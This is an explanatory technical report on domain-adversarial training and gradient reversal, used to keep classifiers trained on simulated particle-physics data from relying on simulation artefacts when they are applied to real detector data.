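# Adversarial training for classifiers trained on simulated data and used on real data

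## Why a classifier trained on simulation can fail on real data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs, or flashes of light in a detector into neutrinos and background. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, or inputs whose correct class is already known. Where labelled examples are scarce, researchers often generate them with a simulation. No simulation is exact, and a network can learn the simulator's errors instead of what it is meant to recognise. It then scores well on simulated test examples and badly on real ones. One remedy, domain-adversarial training, adds a second network that is trained to tell simulated examples from real ones, and trains the classifier to produce internal features from which the second network cannot tell them apart.

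### Why researchers train on simulation

Simulated examples come already labelled, because whoever runs the simulation chooses each example's class before generating it. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) gave the important case of synthetic images, which are abundant and fully labelled but inevitably differ in distribution from real images.

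Particle physicists have even more reason to train classifiers on simulated data. *Reducing model bias in a deep learning classifier* (Perdue, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes the situation at MINERvA, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab in the United States. The detector's data have no labels, but experiments of this kind often already produce very large simulated datasets to help interpret their measurements, and these provide a labelled training set.

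The interesting examples can also be extremely rare. Baikal-GVD is a neutrino telescope made of light sensors on long strings in Lake Baikal. Cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere produce showers of particles, some of which reach the water and give off light much as neutrino events do. *From raw data to neutrino candidates* (Matseiko, Plotnikov and Kharuk, 2026) puts the number of shower events at one million to ten million for each neutrino event. Someone labelling real events by hand would have to go through at least a million to find each neutrino.

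### Simulation artefacts

A simulation artefact is a feature of simulated examples that comes from the simulator's errors and is absent or different in real data. At Baikal-GVD, for example, water currents shift the sensors away from the positions that the simulation assumes, and the simulation only approximates each sensor's efficiency and the lake's optical properties. For collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) lists possible errors at every stage of the simulation, from the calculation of the initial collision to the alignment and calibration of the detector.

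Researchers often don't know why their simulation differs from real data. Carpet-3 is an array of particle detectors in the Caucasus that records cosmic-ray showers, among which physicists search for the few that gamma rays might have started. In *Isotropic diffuse gamma-ray flux limits from Carpet-3 experiment data using neural networks*, Dzhappuev, Dzaparova and colleagues (2026) listed several possible causes of the mismatch between their simulated and measured showers: the physics of particle interactions, the mix of nuclei among the cosmic rays, and unmodelled behaviour of the old scintillator array and its electronics. They had not established how much each contributes.

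A toy experiment in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) clearly shows how much a simulation artefact can increase a network's error. The task is regression rather than classification: the network estimates the energy of a shower. Nine simulated stations each record a pulse, and the area under the pulse carries the information about energy. The training pulses are Gaussian, while those standing in for real data have the same area but a Laplacian shape, with a sharper peak and longer tails. On an energy scale from 0 to 1, the trained network had a mean error of 0.005 on Gaussian pulses and 0.054 on Laplacian ones, about ten times as much.

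The network could use the pulse area in both cases. But if every pulse is Gaussian, the pulse's height, its width, or some other combination of its samples predicts the energy just as well, and Kharuk found that the combination a network used varied between training runs. This makes it hard to guard against an artefact by guessing what the network will use.

Deleting the badly simulated inputs solves only part of the problem. Liu, Formato and Waqas (2026), in *A Multimodal Domain-Adversarial Network for Fragmentation Background Suppression in AMS Heavy Nuclei*, dropped variables such as the raw energy deposit for this reason, but still found disagreement between simulation and real data in the variables they kept. The CMS Collaboration (2025), which works with one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, described two problems with deletion in *Identification of tau leptons using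 a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation*. Some of the imperfect variables are important for recognising tau leptons, which are heavy, short-lived relatives of the electron, so removing them reduces accuracy. The errors also lie in combinations of many variables, which makes the inputs responsible very difficult to find. An earlier CMS tau classifier, trained only on simulation, disagreed with real data more as its score rose, and the highest scores mark the purest samples of taus, which physicists most want to use.

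### How training lets an artefact in

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Adversarial training treats it as two parts. The encoder (or feature extractor) turns an input into a list of internal features, and the label predictor turns those features into a class. In the Carpet-3 network, the encoder reduces readings from 400 detectors and a few quantities reconstructed from the shower to 32 numbers. The label predictor then uses those numbers to compute a score, between 0 and 1, of how strongly the event resembles a gamma ray.

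Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single example equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A network that gave the correct class 90% has a loss of about 0.11 on that example; one that gave it 10% has a loss of about 2.3. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves every weight w a little way against its slope,

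w ← w − μ · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and μ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A procedure called backpropagation computes the slopes with the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working back through the label predictor into the encoder.

Ordinary training computes this loss only on simulated examples. Using a feature that predicts the class in simulation therefore lowers the loss, whether or not the feature exists in nature, and no real examples are included to penalize the classifier for relying on it.

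### Two kinds of shift between the domains

The labelled simulated data form the source domain, and the real data on which the classifier will be used, usually unlabelled, form the target domain. Domain adaptation methods adapt a classifier trained on the source domain to the target domain. The two domains can differ in how common each class y is, p(y), or in what the inputs x in a class look like, p(x | y).

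Label shift is a difference in p(y) between the training data and the real data, with p(x | y) unchanged. For example, a fruit-sorting machine might be trained on equal numbers of apples and pears, then used in an orchard where the apples look the same but make up nine fruits in ten. A scientific example comes from the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer (AMS), a particle detector on the International Space Station. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to separate phosphorus nuclei from sulphur nuclei that break up inside the detector and are mistaken for phosphorus. They used 100,000 simulated events of each type, but the flight data that passed the same selection contained a larger share of phosphorus.

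Conditional shift is a difference in p(x | y) between the training data and the data the classifier is used on. Perdue and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier that is trained on animals in captivity and then used on animals in the wild. A picture of a lion still has the label "lion", but there is no longer a fence in the background. The displaced sensors at Baikal-GVD also cause conditional shift, because a muon crossing the lake along a given path produces a somewhat different pattern of signals from the simulated one.

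Real problems usually involve both kinds of difference. The AMS simulation differs from flight data in its class proportions and, slightly, in its detector response. The distinction matters because a network trained to tell simulated examples from real ones will pick up either kind. In the orchard example, apples are more common in the target domain, so looking like an apple is evidence that a fruit comes from that domain. An encoder trained to hide the domain would then also be pushed to hide the features that distinguish apples from other fruit.

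### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers to isolate the mechanism. A classifier uses two on/off features, A and B, to distinguish two equally common classes, 0 and 1. Feature A matches the class 85% of the time in both simulated and real data. Feature B is an artefact of the simulation, where it is on for 95% of class 1 and 5% of class 0. In real data, it is always off. A and B are independent within each class.

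The best possible classifier on the simulated data ignores A and follows B. The choice between them matters only when they disagree, which happens in 18.5% of simulated examples. B is right and A wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of all simulated examples, and A is right and B wrong in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. Following B is therefore correct in about three-quarters of the disagreements, and a classifier that always does so is 95% accurate on simulated data. On real data B is always off, so the same classifier assigns every example to class 0 and is right half the time.

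The adversary is a second network that receives the features of equal numbers of simulated and real examples and classifies each one as simulated or real. B is on in half of the simulated examples and in none of the real ones, so the adversary's best rule is to classify an example as simulated when B is on and as real when B is off. That rule is right for half of the simulated examples and all of the real ones, or 75% overall. The adversary can do no better than chance from A alone, because A is on half the time in both domains.

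| Feature in use | Accuracy on simulation | Accuracy on real data | Adversary's accuracy from that feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B (artefact) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| A (genuine) | 85% | 85% | 50% |

On simulated test data, the classifier that uses B beats the one that uses A by ten points, so anyone choosing between them on that data would pick the wrong one. Domain-adversarial training exploits the signal in the last column, which can be computed without labels for the real data, as long as we know which examples are real. If training pushes the encoder to bring the adversary's accuracy down to 50%, the encoder must discard B, and the classifier falls back on A. It then loses ten points on simulated data and gains 35 on real data. The example is favorable to this method because it has no label shift and contains a second feature that works in both domains.

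### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

"Adversarial training" also has another, probably more familiar meaning, which is training a classifier on deliberately distorted inputs, without a second network. At each step, a program works out which small change to an example would most increase the classifier's loss, applies the change, and trains the classifier on the altered example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper on the technique, reports that this training reduced a network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

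Physicists use both training on distorted inputs and domain-adversarial training against simulation errors, so the two are easy to confuse. Stein and colleagues trained on distorted inputs so that a classifier of jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce, would depend less on properties peculiar to the simulation. They mention joint training with an adversary network as related work. Sarkar (2026) reports in *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* that CMS's newest jet classifier learns from distorted inputs, while its tau classifier uses domain adaptation. Distorting inputs requires only the labelled simulation, whereas domain-adversarial training also needs real examples, because its second network learns to tell them from simulated ones. The rest of this report covers domain-adversarial training.

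### A short history

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the method in its present form, with synthetic training images as a motivating case. It used a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Ajakan and colleagues reported the same idea that year, with more of the theory. The two groups then combined their work in a long journal paper (Ganin et al., 2016), which is the standard description of the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

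Particle physicists quickly adopted gradient reversal. *Gradient reversal for MC/real data calibration* (Ryzhikov and Ustyuzhanin, 2017), a poster presented at a conference in Seattle in August 2017, applied it to the search for a rare decay of the tau lepton. In the 2018 MINERvA study, Perdue and colleagues measured the benefit on a second simulation with deliberately altered physics, in place of real data, because real detector data have no labels. This was a sensible way to test the principle, but it left open how well the method would handle errors that nobody had introduced on purpose.

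By 2025 at least one large experiment was using the method routinely. The CMS Collaboration trained its tau classifier with real collisions from 2018 and introduced it for analyses of data recorded from 2022 onwards. Work from Baikal-GVD and AMS followed in May and June 2026, and in November Dzhappuev and colleagues used a domain-adversarial network and 1,078 days of Carpet-3 observations to set limits on the flux of high-energy gamma rays. Results in astronomy have been more mixed. In a search for close pairs of active galactic nuclei in images from the Euclid space telescope, a DANN learned features common to simulated and real images but did not reduce false positives on the real ones (*Euclid*, 2025).

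## Deciding whether adversarial training is needed

Simulated and real data always differ a little, so finding a difference is not enough reason to use adversarial training. The difference may not affect the classifier, or it may be pure label shift, in which case adversarial training can do harm. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier designed to cope with drifting data and found that its adaptation made results measurably worse on three of 14 datasets. They cite this as a reason to run a detector before any adaptation. Three checks can serve as that detector, and none needs labels for individual real examples.

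### Comparing the classifier's scores

The most direct check is to train the classifier on simulation alone and see whether it gives similar scores to real and simulated examples. This requires a control sample of real examples in which the proportions of each class are known or well estimated, along with simulated examples that pass the same selection. Otherwise, a difference in scores might only mean that the real sample contains more of one class.

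The CMS Collaboration compared its tau classifier's scores on real and simulated data. *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* describes the control sample, in which a Z boson decays into two taus and one of them decays into a muon. The physicists estimated that 76% of the tau candidates in this sample were genuine. Before adaptation, the real and simulated counts differed by 17.4% in the bin with the highest scores.

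The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance condenses such a comparison into one number,

D = max over s of |F_sim(s) − F_real(s)|,

where F(s) is the fraction of examples with a score of s or less. In the constructed example with features A and B, the classifier that follows the artefact puts half of the simulated examples and none of the real ones in class 1, so D is 0.5. For the classifier that follows the genuine feature, D is 0.

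*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition that used this distance as an entry requirement. The competition was based on data from LHCb, another detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Entrants trained their classifiers on simulated signal and real background, so a classifier could score well just by distinguishing simulated data from real data. The organisers therefore supplied real and simulated examples of a control decay and required D to be below 0.09 on them. Other problems may need a stricter or looser limit.

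Some general evidence supports starting with the scores. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shifts on several datasets, and running statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best.

Sometimes the check shows that no adaptation is necessary. Physicists working on DAMPE, a satellite that measures cosmic rays, use a neural network to pick out electrons among far more numerous protons. *A neural network classifier for electron identification on the DAMPE experiment* (2021) compares the network's output on real and simulated data in six energy ranges, from 24 GeV to 10.4 TeV. After a scaling correction to the simulation, only small differences remained, which the physicists proposed to count as a systematic uncertainty in the final measurement.

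Even a good control sample rarely matches the composition of its simulated counterpart exactly. At Carpet-3, the simulated background consists of showers started by protons, while the real showers also include some started by heavier nuclei. Dzhappuev and colleagues therefore expected the two score distributions to differ slightly even after successful adaptation.

### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

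If the scores disagree, the next step is to find out where the data differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a simple procedure. The first step is to label simulated examples 0 and an equal number of real examples 1, shuffle them, and split them into two parts. A new classifier is then trained on one part to predict the domain, and its accuracy is measured on the other. This classifier is separate from the one that does the scientific task and is not used to train it.

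If the two samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test examples. With 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 52% would be four standard deviations above chance. It would almost certainly reflect a real but very small difference. With large samples, the accuracy itself is more useful than its statistical significance.

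The procedure can find differences that no comparison of single variables would show. *A Convolutional Neural Network based Cascade Reconstruction for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2021) demonstrates this with data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole. The physicists added artificial pairs of variables to the data. Each variable had the same distribution in both domains, but some pairs were positively correlated in the real events and negatively correlated in the simulated ones. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, separated the domains with an AUC of 0.90. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real example gets a higher "real" score than a randomly chosen simulated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The forest also correctly ranked the artificial variables by how much they differed between the domains.

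A high score on this test shows that the domains differ, but not that the scientific classifier uses the difference. The domain classifier can use anything that separates the samples, and much of that may be irrelevant to the scientific task. For example, if every real photograph of a cat or dog had a date stamp in the corner and no simulated one did, a domain classifier could reach 100% accuracy, but a cat classifier that ignored the corner would still work well.

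Nguyen and colleagues measured how often such false alarms happen. On seven of their 14 datasets, the shift caused no accuracy loss large enough to count as harmful. Maximum mean discrepancy, a standard two-sample test, still flagged the shift almost every time on five of those seven. One of the five was Adult Income, a census dataset on which the classifier was 9.4 points more accurate after the shift. Like a domain classifier, this test compares the samples without reference to the task, so it has the same weakness.

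The difference between simulated and real data can also come from the mix of events in each sample. Most real events at Baikal-GVD are cosmic-ray showers arriving from above. Matseiko and colleagues used a simulated sample that was half showers and half neutrinos, so an event's direction alone was a strong clue to whether it was simulated or real, even though errors in simulating direction were not the cause.

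Running the same test on the network's *outputs* comes closer to measuring harm. The IceCube network estimates the direction and energy of neutrinos, and the random forest could hardly separate real from simulated events using those estimates and their uncertainties (AUC 0.52). When the physicists raised the detector noise in the simulation by 1000%, the network's directional errors grew by a factor of up to 2.3, and the AUC rose to 0.72. But output tests still react to composition, so they need a control sample as much as a score comparison does.

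### Testing real events with an autoencoder

Neither check cleanly separates label shift from conditional shift. For that, Kharuk suggests an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. Its encoder squeezes the input x into a short list of numbers, and a second part, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error,

(1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²,

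where x̂ is the rebuilt input and the sum runs over its n components. Because the bottleneck is too narrow to pass everything on, the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in its training data. If those data are all simulated, it learns the regularities of the simulation, and should do badly on events that break them.

The check compares the mean reconstruction error on real events with that on simulated events kept out of training. A ratio near 1 suggests that the real events look like ones the simulation can produce. A much higher ratio suggests conditional shift. Label shift has little effect because the autoencoder rebuilds one event at a time: in the orchard example, having more apples does not make any single apple harder to rebuild. (The average can still move somewhat if apples are harder to rebuild than pears.)

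Kharuk tried this on the toy air-shower experiment with Gaussian and Laplacian pulses, part of a benchmark from August 2026. The nine stations stand in a grid, 1,500 metres apart. The area S of each pulse depends on the shower's energy E, on the same scale from 0 to 1, and on the station's distance r from the shower's axis:

S = 100 · 10^E · (r / 800 m)^−β.

The "real" events are simulated too, so Kharuk knows their true energies and can measure every error. Three mismatches can be switched on separately or together:

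- **Pulse shape.** This is the artefact already described, with Gaussian pulses in the source domain and Laplacian ones in the target.
- **Physics.** The exponent β is 3.0 in the source, but grows with energy from 3.0 to 3.5 in the target, so the signal of an energetic shower falls off faster with distance than the simulation predicts.
- **Energy spectrum.** The domains contain different proportions of low- and high-energy showers. This is label shift.

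The ratio of reconstruction errors was 1.0 for the spectrum mismatch and about 20 for each of the other two mismatches. Kharuk also explains that comparing the task network's internal features would be less reliable, because a network trained on simulation may map unfamiliar events onto familiar features, which hides the difference.

Energy estimation is regression, but most of this carries over to classification. The energy takes the place of the class, and the spectrum takes the place of the class proportions. The encoder and adversary work the same way, and only the label predictor and its loss change. The sizes of the errors do not carry over. The same mismatch could do less damage to a classifier, because its score can shift a little without crossing the threshold between classes, or more damage if many examples lie near the threshold.

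A high ratio is better evidence than a low one. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, showed that an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild inputs far from its training data. In their simplest example, the training points lie along a diagonal line in two dimensions. The autoencoder only needs to encode the position along the line, so it can rebuild any other point on that line, however distant. A detector fault that made all signals 10% too strong might go undetected for the same reason, because in Kharuk's formula it would look like a slightly higher energy.

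Some differences can also be too small to change the reconstruction error much. *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (2018) reports training an autoencoder on jets from the simulator Pythia and testing it on jets from another, Herwig, which models the formation of particles from quarks and gluons differently. The reconstruction error depended only weakly on the simulator. This helped with the paper's goal of finding unusual jets, but it means that a classifier sensitive to such details could fail on data that an autoencoder reconstructs well. A classifier could also work well on data that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly, because the autoencoder must reconstruct every part of an event, including parts that the classifier doesn't use.

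### What adaptation did in the two simplest cases

With only the pulse shape mismatched, adversarial training cut the mean error on the target from 0.054 to 0.008, close to the 0.0054 that Kharuk measured when the two domains matched. The only thing that gave away the domain was the pulse's shape, and the network could estimate the energy without it. The result was also easy to obtain: adaptation worked for any adversary strength λ from 0.005 to 0.05. (λ sets how hard training pushes the encoder to hide the domain, relative to doing its task well.)

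The spectrum mismatch, by contrast, did not require adaptation. Kharuk measured the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true energy spectra, which is the average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Without adaptation, this distance was 0.003, as good as with matched domains. The labelled training events covered the whole energy range evenly, so the network had already learned to estimate shower energies throughout it.

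Adaptation could only make this worse, for the same reason as in the orchard example. The domains differed only in their energies, so training pushed the encoder to discard information about them. At λ = 0.05, a setting that worked well for the pulse shape, the distance rose to 0.009. From λ = 0.15 upwards, training collapsed and the estimated energies were unrelated to the true ones.

Label shift can still matter for a classifier. The energy of a shower in the benchmark can be determined with little uncertainty, whereas classes often overlap. If a fruit could be an apple or a pear, the best guess depends on which is more common in the orchard. Adjusting for the new proportions corrects for this and doesn't require hiding any features.

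### Why not delete the badly simulated inputs?

When a mismatch found with the domain classifier comes from a few inputs, removing them seems simpler than training an adversary and is sometimes reasonable. For example, the CMS Collaboration removed the coordinates of a track's point of closest approach from its tau classifier because the simulation modelled them badly.

But the CMS Collaboration's objection that some badly simulated inputs are too useful to lose also applies elsewhere. Dzhappuev and colleagues give the example of muon density in a shower. Showers started by gamma rays contain fewer muons than those started by nuclei, so muon density is one of the main ways to tell them apart, and the Carpet-3 classifier would be much worse without it.

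Deleting inputs can also leave some of the mismatch behind, as it did at AMS. IceCube physicists removed the variables that contributed most to the disagreement between simulation and data, but the AUC for telling the two apart fell only from 0.687 to 0.624 (Soedingrekso, Hoinka and Börner, 2019, *Model-independent Measurement of the Atmospheric Muon Neutrino Energy Spectrum*). Errors in combinations of inputs are hard to remove cleanly because there are so many combinations. The CMS tau classifier's 43 high-level inputs form 903 pairs, not counting larger combinations or its detailed particle data.

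### Choosing a training scheme

Kharuk's recommendations depend on the autoencoder test and on how well the experimenter knows the real energy spectrum. For a classifier, the equivalent of the energy spectrum is the class proportions in the real data. A "local" mismatch arises at a single level of the data, such as the pulse in each station.

| Knowledge of the real spectrum | Mismatch | Recommended training |
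| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | None detected | No adaptation |
| Trustworthy | Any | Standard DANN, with an adversary that sees the whole event |
| Approximate | Local | Adapt the station-level encoder first and then train the rest, or use a station-level adversary with reweighted simulation |
| Approximate | Not local | An adversary that sees the whole event, with reweighted simulation |

Reweighting adjusts how much each simulated event counts so that the simulated events' estimated spectrum matches that of the real events. The adversary then can't use the spectrum to tell the two domains apart.

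The dividing lines in this table come from a toy experiment. Kharuk gives no numerical cut-off for the reconstruction ratio, and did not need one because the results were 1.0 and 20. A real detector could easily produce a ratio of 1.5 from a mild mismatch that may or may not matter. One way to interpret such a value would be to copy the IceCube noise test, altering the simulation by known amounts and measuring how large the ratio becomes before the classifier's accuracy on the altered events starts to fall.

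## The training objective and the gradient reversal layer

The standard DANN in Kharuk's table is the network Ganin and colleagues described. It adds an adversary and a second loss to an ordinary classifier, with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary.

### Three sets of weights and two losses

The encoder has weights θ_f, the label predictor θ_y and the adversary θ_d. The adversary receives the encoder's features f and outputs q, its estimate of the probability that the example is real.

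L_class is the label predictor's cross-entropy, averaged over the simulated examples. L_domain is the adversary's cross-entropy. With equal numbers of simulated and real examples, it is

L_domain = −½ · [mean of ln(1 − q) over simulated examples + mean of ln q over real examples].

If the features contain no information about the domain, the adversary's best output is q = ½ for every example. L_domain is then −ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.693. A lower value means that the adversary can partly distinguish the domains.

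Training looks for weights that meet two conditions together:

- θ_f and θ_y minimise L_class − λ · L_domain.
- θ_d minimises L_domain.

Both losses depend on the encoder's features. L_domain does not depend on θ_y, so the label predictor minimises L_class, as in ordinary training. Weights that meet both conditions form a saddle point. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, describe it as an equilibrium between three players, in which none of the three networks can lower its own objective by changing only its own weights.

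The constructed example with features A (genuine) and B (artefact) shows how λ determines which features the encoder passes on. Suppose the encoder can pass on either feature, both or neither, and the other two networks make the best possible use of what they receive.

| Features passed on | L_class | L_domain | L_class − λ · L_domain at λ = 0.5 | The same at λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
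| A and B | 0.142 | 0.440 | **−0.078** | −0.739 |
| B only | 0.199 | 0.477 | −0.040 | −0.756 |
| A only | 0.423 | 0.693 | 0.076 | **−0.964** |
| Neither | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.347 | −0.693 |

When λ is below about 1.1, for example 0.5, the encoder does best by passing on both features, so the artefact remains. When λ is higher, for example 2, it does best by passing on only A. Dropping A as well never helps, because this raises L_class without raising L_domain, which is already at its maximum.

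Values of λ from different papers are not always comparable. Ganin and colleagues add the mean domain losses on simulated and real data instead of averaging them, which doubles the domain term. Fatkhullin (2019), in *Domain Adversarial Learning to Reduce Training Bias in ttH(bb) Search at ATLAS*, averages them, so the λ of 1.2 chosen there corresponds to 0.6 in Ganin and colleagues' convention. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026), which adapts a classifier from simulated to real gamma-ray spectra, uses the same objective but writes κ instead of λ.

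### The update rules and the reversal layer

Gradient descent turns the two conditions into three updates, which Ganin and Lempitsky gave in this form:

θ_f ← θ_f − μ · (∂L_class/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_domain/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ · ∂L_class/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ · ∂L_domain/∂θ_d

Only the minus sign in front of λ is unusual. With a plus sign, the encoder would make simulated and real features *more* different, since that also lowers L_domain.

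The minus sign is awkward to program because deep-learning software normally computes the gradient of one total loss by backpropagation and updates every weight to reduce that loss. If the total is L_class + L_domain, the encoder learns features that make simulated and real data easier to tell apart, when it should do the opposite. If the total is L_class − λ · L_domain, the encoder is trained correctly, but the adversary is trained to maximise its own loss.

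The gradient reversal layer gets round this. It sits between the encoder and the adversary, has no weights of its own, and follows a different rule in each direction:

- forwards: R(f) = f
- backwards: dR/df = −λ · I, where I is the identity matrix

The gradient reversal layer leaves its input unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient. No mathematical function does both, because the slope of R(f) = f is 1. Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function". Programmers can still implement it because software lets them specify a layer's forward and backward calculations separately.

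To see that the layer produces the right updates, suppose that the software minimises L_class + L_domain with the layer in place. Backpropagation from L_domain reaches the adversary's weights first. They lie on the far side of the layer, so their gradient is the ordinary ∂L_domain/∂θ_d. Further back, the gradient crosses the layer and picks up a factor of −λ on its way to the encoder:

(∂L_domain/∂f) · (−λ) · (∂f/∂θ_f) = −λ · ∂L_domain/∂θ_f.

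The gradient of L_class reaches the encoder through the label predictor, without passing through the reversal layer. The software adds it to the reversed gradient from the domain classifier, as it does wherever a network branches, and the sum is the bracketed term in the encoder's update. A single ordinary backward pass therefore gives all three updates.

The minus sign is easy to apply twice by mistake. The gradient reversal layer already supplies one, but the journal paper by Ganin and colleagues also puts a minus sign before the domain term in its formula for the combined loss. The earlier conference paper has a plus sign there. A program that used the layer with the journal formula would train the adversary to misclassify the domain and the encoder to make the domain easier to identify.

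Papers also differ on whether to multiply the adversary's update by λ. Ganin and colleagues do so in their general update rules, as does *Bridging simulation and reality in subsurface radar-based sensing* (2025). A small λ then slows the adversary's learning as well as weakening its effect on the encoder. At λ = 0.05, the adversary learns at a twentieth of the normal rate. In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually for the encoder but fixed it at 1 for the adversary, so that the adversary would learn as fast as the label predictor. The choice matters less with optimisers such as Adadelta, which Fatkhullin used, because they rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient and so largely cancel a constant factor.

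### One update of one weight

If an encoder weight has a class gradient of 0.4 and a domain gradient of 0.3, raising it would increase both losses. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight changes by −0.1 · (0.4 − λ · 0.3). Multiplying that change by each gradient gives the approximate effect on each loss.

| λ | Change in the weight | Effect on L_class | Effect on L_domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
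| 0 (no adversary) | −0.04 | −0.016 | −0.012 |
| 0.5 | −0.025 | −0.010 | −0.0075 |
| 2 | +0.02 | +0.008 | +0.006 |

Without the adversary, the step improves classification but also makes the domains easier to tell apart. At λ = 0.5, the weight moves less far in the same direction. Above λ = 4/3, the adversary's gradient outweighs the classification gradient and the weight moves in the opposite direction. At λ = 2, the step therefore makes classification on simulated data slightly worse.

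The loss of simulated accuracy is intended if the weight carries an artefact. But if the weight carries a genuine feature that happens to be more common in one domain, the same update removes something the classifier needs. Neither gradient can be used to tell which case applies.

Sometimes the same weight change serves both aims. If the domain gradient were −0.3, lowering the weight would help the classifier and also hide the domain. At λ = 0.5, the weight would then fall by 0.055, more than in ordinary training.

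### The training algorithm

In the image experiments of Ganin and colleagues, each batch held 128 examples, half simulated or otherwise labelled and half from the target domain. With that batch size, training repeats these steps:

1. Draw 64 simulated examples with their class labels and 64 real examples without. Give the simulated ones domain label 0 and the real ones domain label 1.
2. Pass all 128 examples through the encoder.
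3. Send the features of the 64 simulated examples to the label predictor and compute L_class.
4. Send the features of all 128 examples through the reversal layer to the adversary and compute L_domain.
5. Add the two losses and run backpropagation once.
6. Update θ_f, θ_y and θ_d together.

The adversary is needed only during training. Afterward, the encoder and label predictor classify real examples at the same speed as an ordinary classifier.

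The simulated examples in steps 3 and 4 can be different. Matseiko and colleagues use three samples at Baikal-GVD: labelled simulation for the class loss, and separate sets of simulated and real events for the domain loss. The CMS physicists also use separate data for the two losses, and compute the domain loss only on tau candidates from the control sample. They first train the classifier without an adversary, then add the adversary and continue training, according to *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation*.

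Ganin and colleagues isolated the effect of the reversed gradient in a toy experiment. The two classes were interlocking crescents of points on a plane, and the target domain was the same crescents rotated by 35°. They trained two networks, each with 15 hidden neurons and an adversary, but in one they stopped the adversary's gradient from reaching the encoder. That network classified the original points well but misclassified some of the rotated ones, and its adversary roughly captured the rotation. The network with the reversed gradient classified every point in both domains correctly, and its adversary failed to separate the domains. Since nothing else differed, the improvement must have come from the gradient sent back to the encoder.

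### Other ways to program the same objective

A reversal layer is convenient but not essential. One alternative is to use two optimisers, the routines that adjust the weights. The first updates the encoder and label predictor to minimise L_class − λ · L_domain, and the second updates the adversary to minimise L_domain. If both compute their gradients from the same batch before either changes any weights, the result is identical to gradient reversal.

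A program can also alternate, updating the adversary with the encoder frozen and then the encoder with the adversary frozen. This allows several adversary steps for each encoder step, which helps if the adversary learns too slowly. *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Extreme Value Theory* (2021) gives two reasons for preferring a single joint step: it needs less computation, and it removes settings that would otherwise need tuning, such as the number of steps each network takes per turn.

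When the encoder and adversary are updated alternately, the encoder often minimises the domain loss with the labels swapped instead of maximising the original loss. Both methods push the features in the same direction, but the gradients differ in size. For a simulated example, the slope of the domain loss with respect to the adversary's raw score is q, the adversary's predicted probability that the example is real. If the adversary is confident and correct, with q = 0.01, the reversed gradient is proportional to 0.01 and the encoder hardly changes. With swapped labels, the gradient is proportional to 1 − q, or 0.99.

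This weak signal is a recognised problem when the domains are easy to separate, as Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, point out. But experiments disagree about whether swapped labels help:

- Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement.
- *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports steadier training in some early experiments, and advises trying both.
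- *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found gradient reversal generally more effective across its tasks, and faster, because the alternative needed two backward passes.

Gradient reversal is the simpler method to start with. Swapped labels are worth trying if the adversary's loss drops close to zero early in training and stays there.

### Why the adversary must still learn to succeed

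The adversary is trained to do well, even though the aim is for it to fail, because a network can fail for reasons unrelated to the features. An adversary trained to maximise its own loss could learn to label every simulated example real and every real one simulated. Its loss would be very high, but the features would still reveal the domain perfectly.

The encoder also depends on the adversary for information, because the domain gradient shows how to change a feature to increase the error of that particular adversary. If the adversary's output does not change with feature B, the gradient through B is zero and does not push the encoder to remove B. This is why the gradient is reversed only for the encoder. The CMS physicists left the sign unchanged in the adversary's own layers so that its performance would measure how well the shared features still separate real data from simulation.

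Training can also fail to converge because each network keeps adjusting to the other's changes. Suppose the encoder has one weight u, the adversary has one weight v, and the domain loss is u · v, which the encoder maximises and the adversary minimises. The solution is u = v = 0, but each joint gradient step with learning rate μ multiplies the distance from that point by √(1 + μ²). With μ = 0.1, the weights are 64% farther from the solution after 100 steps than at the start.

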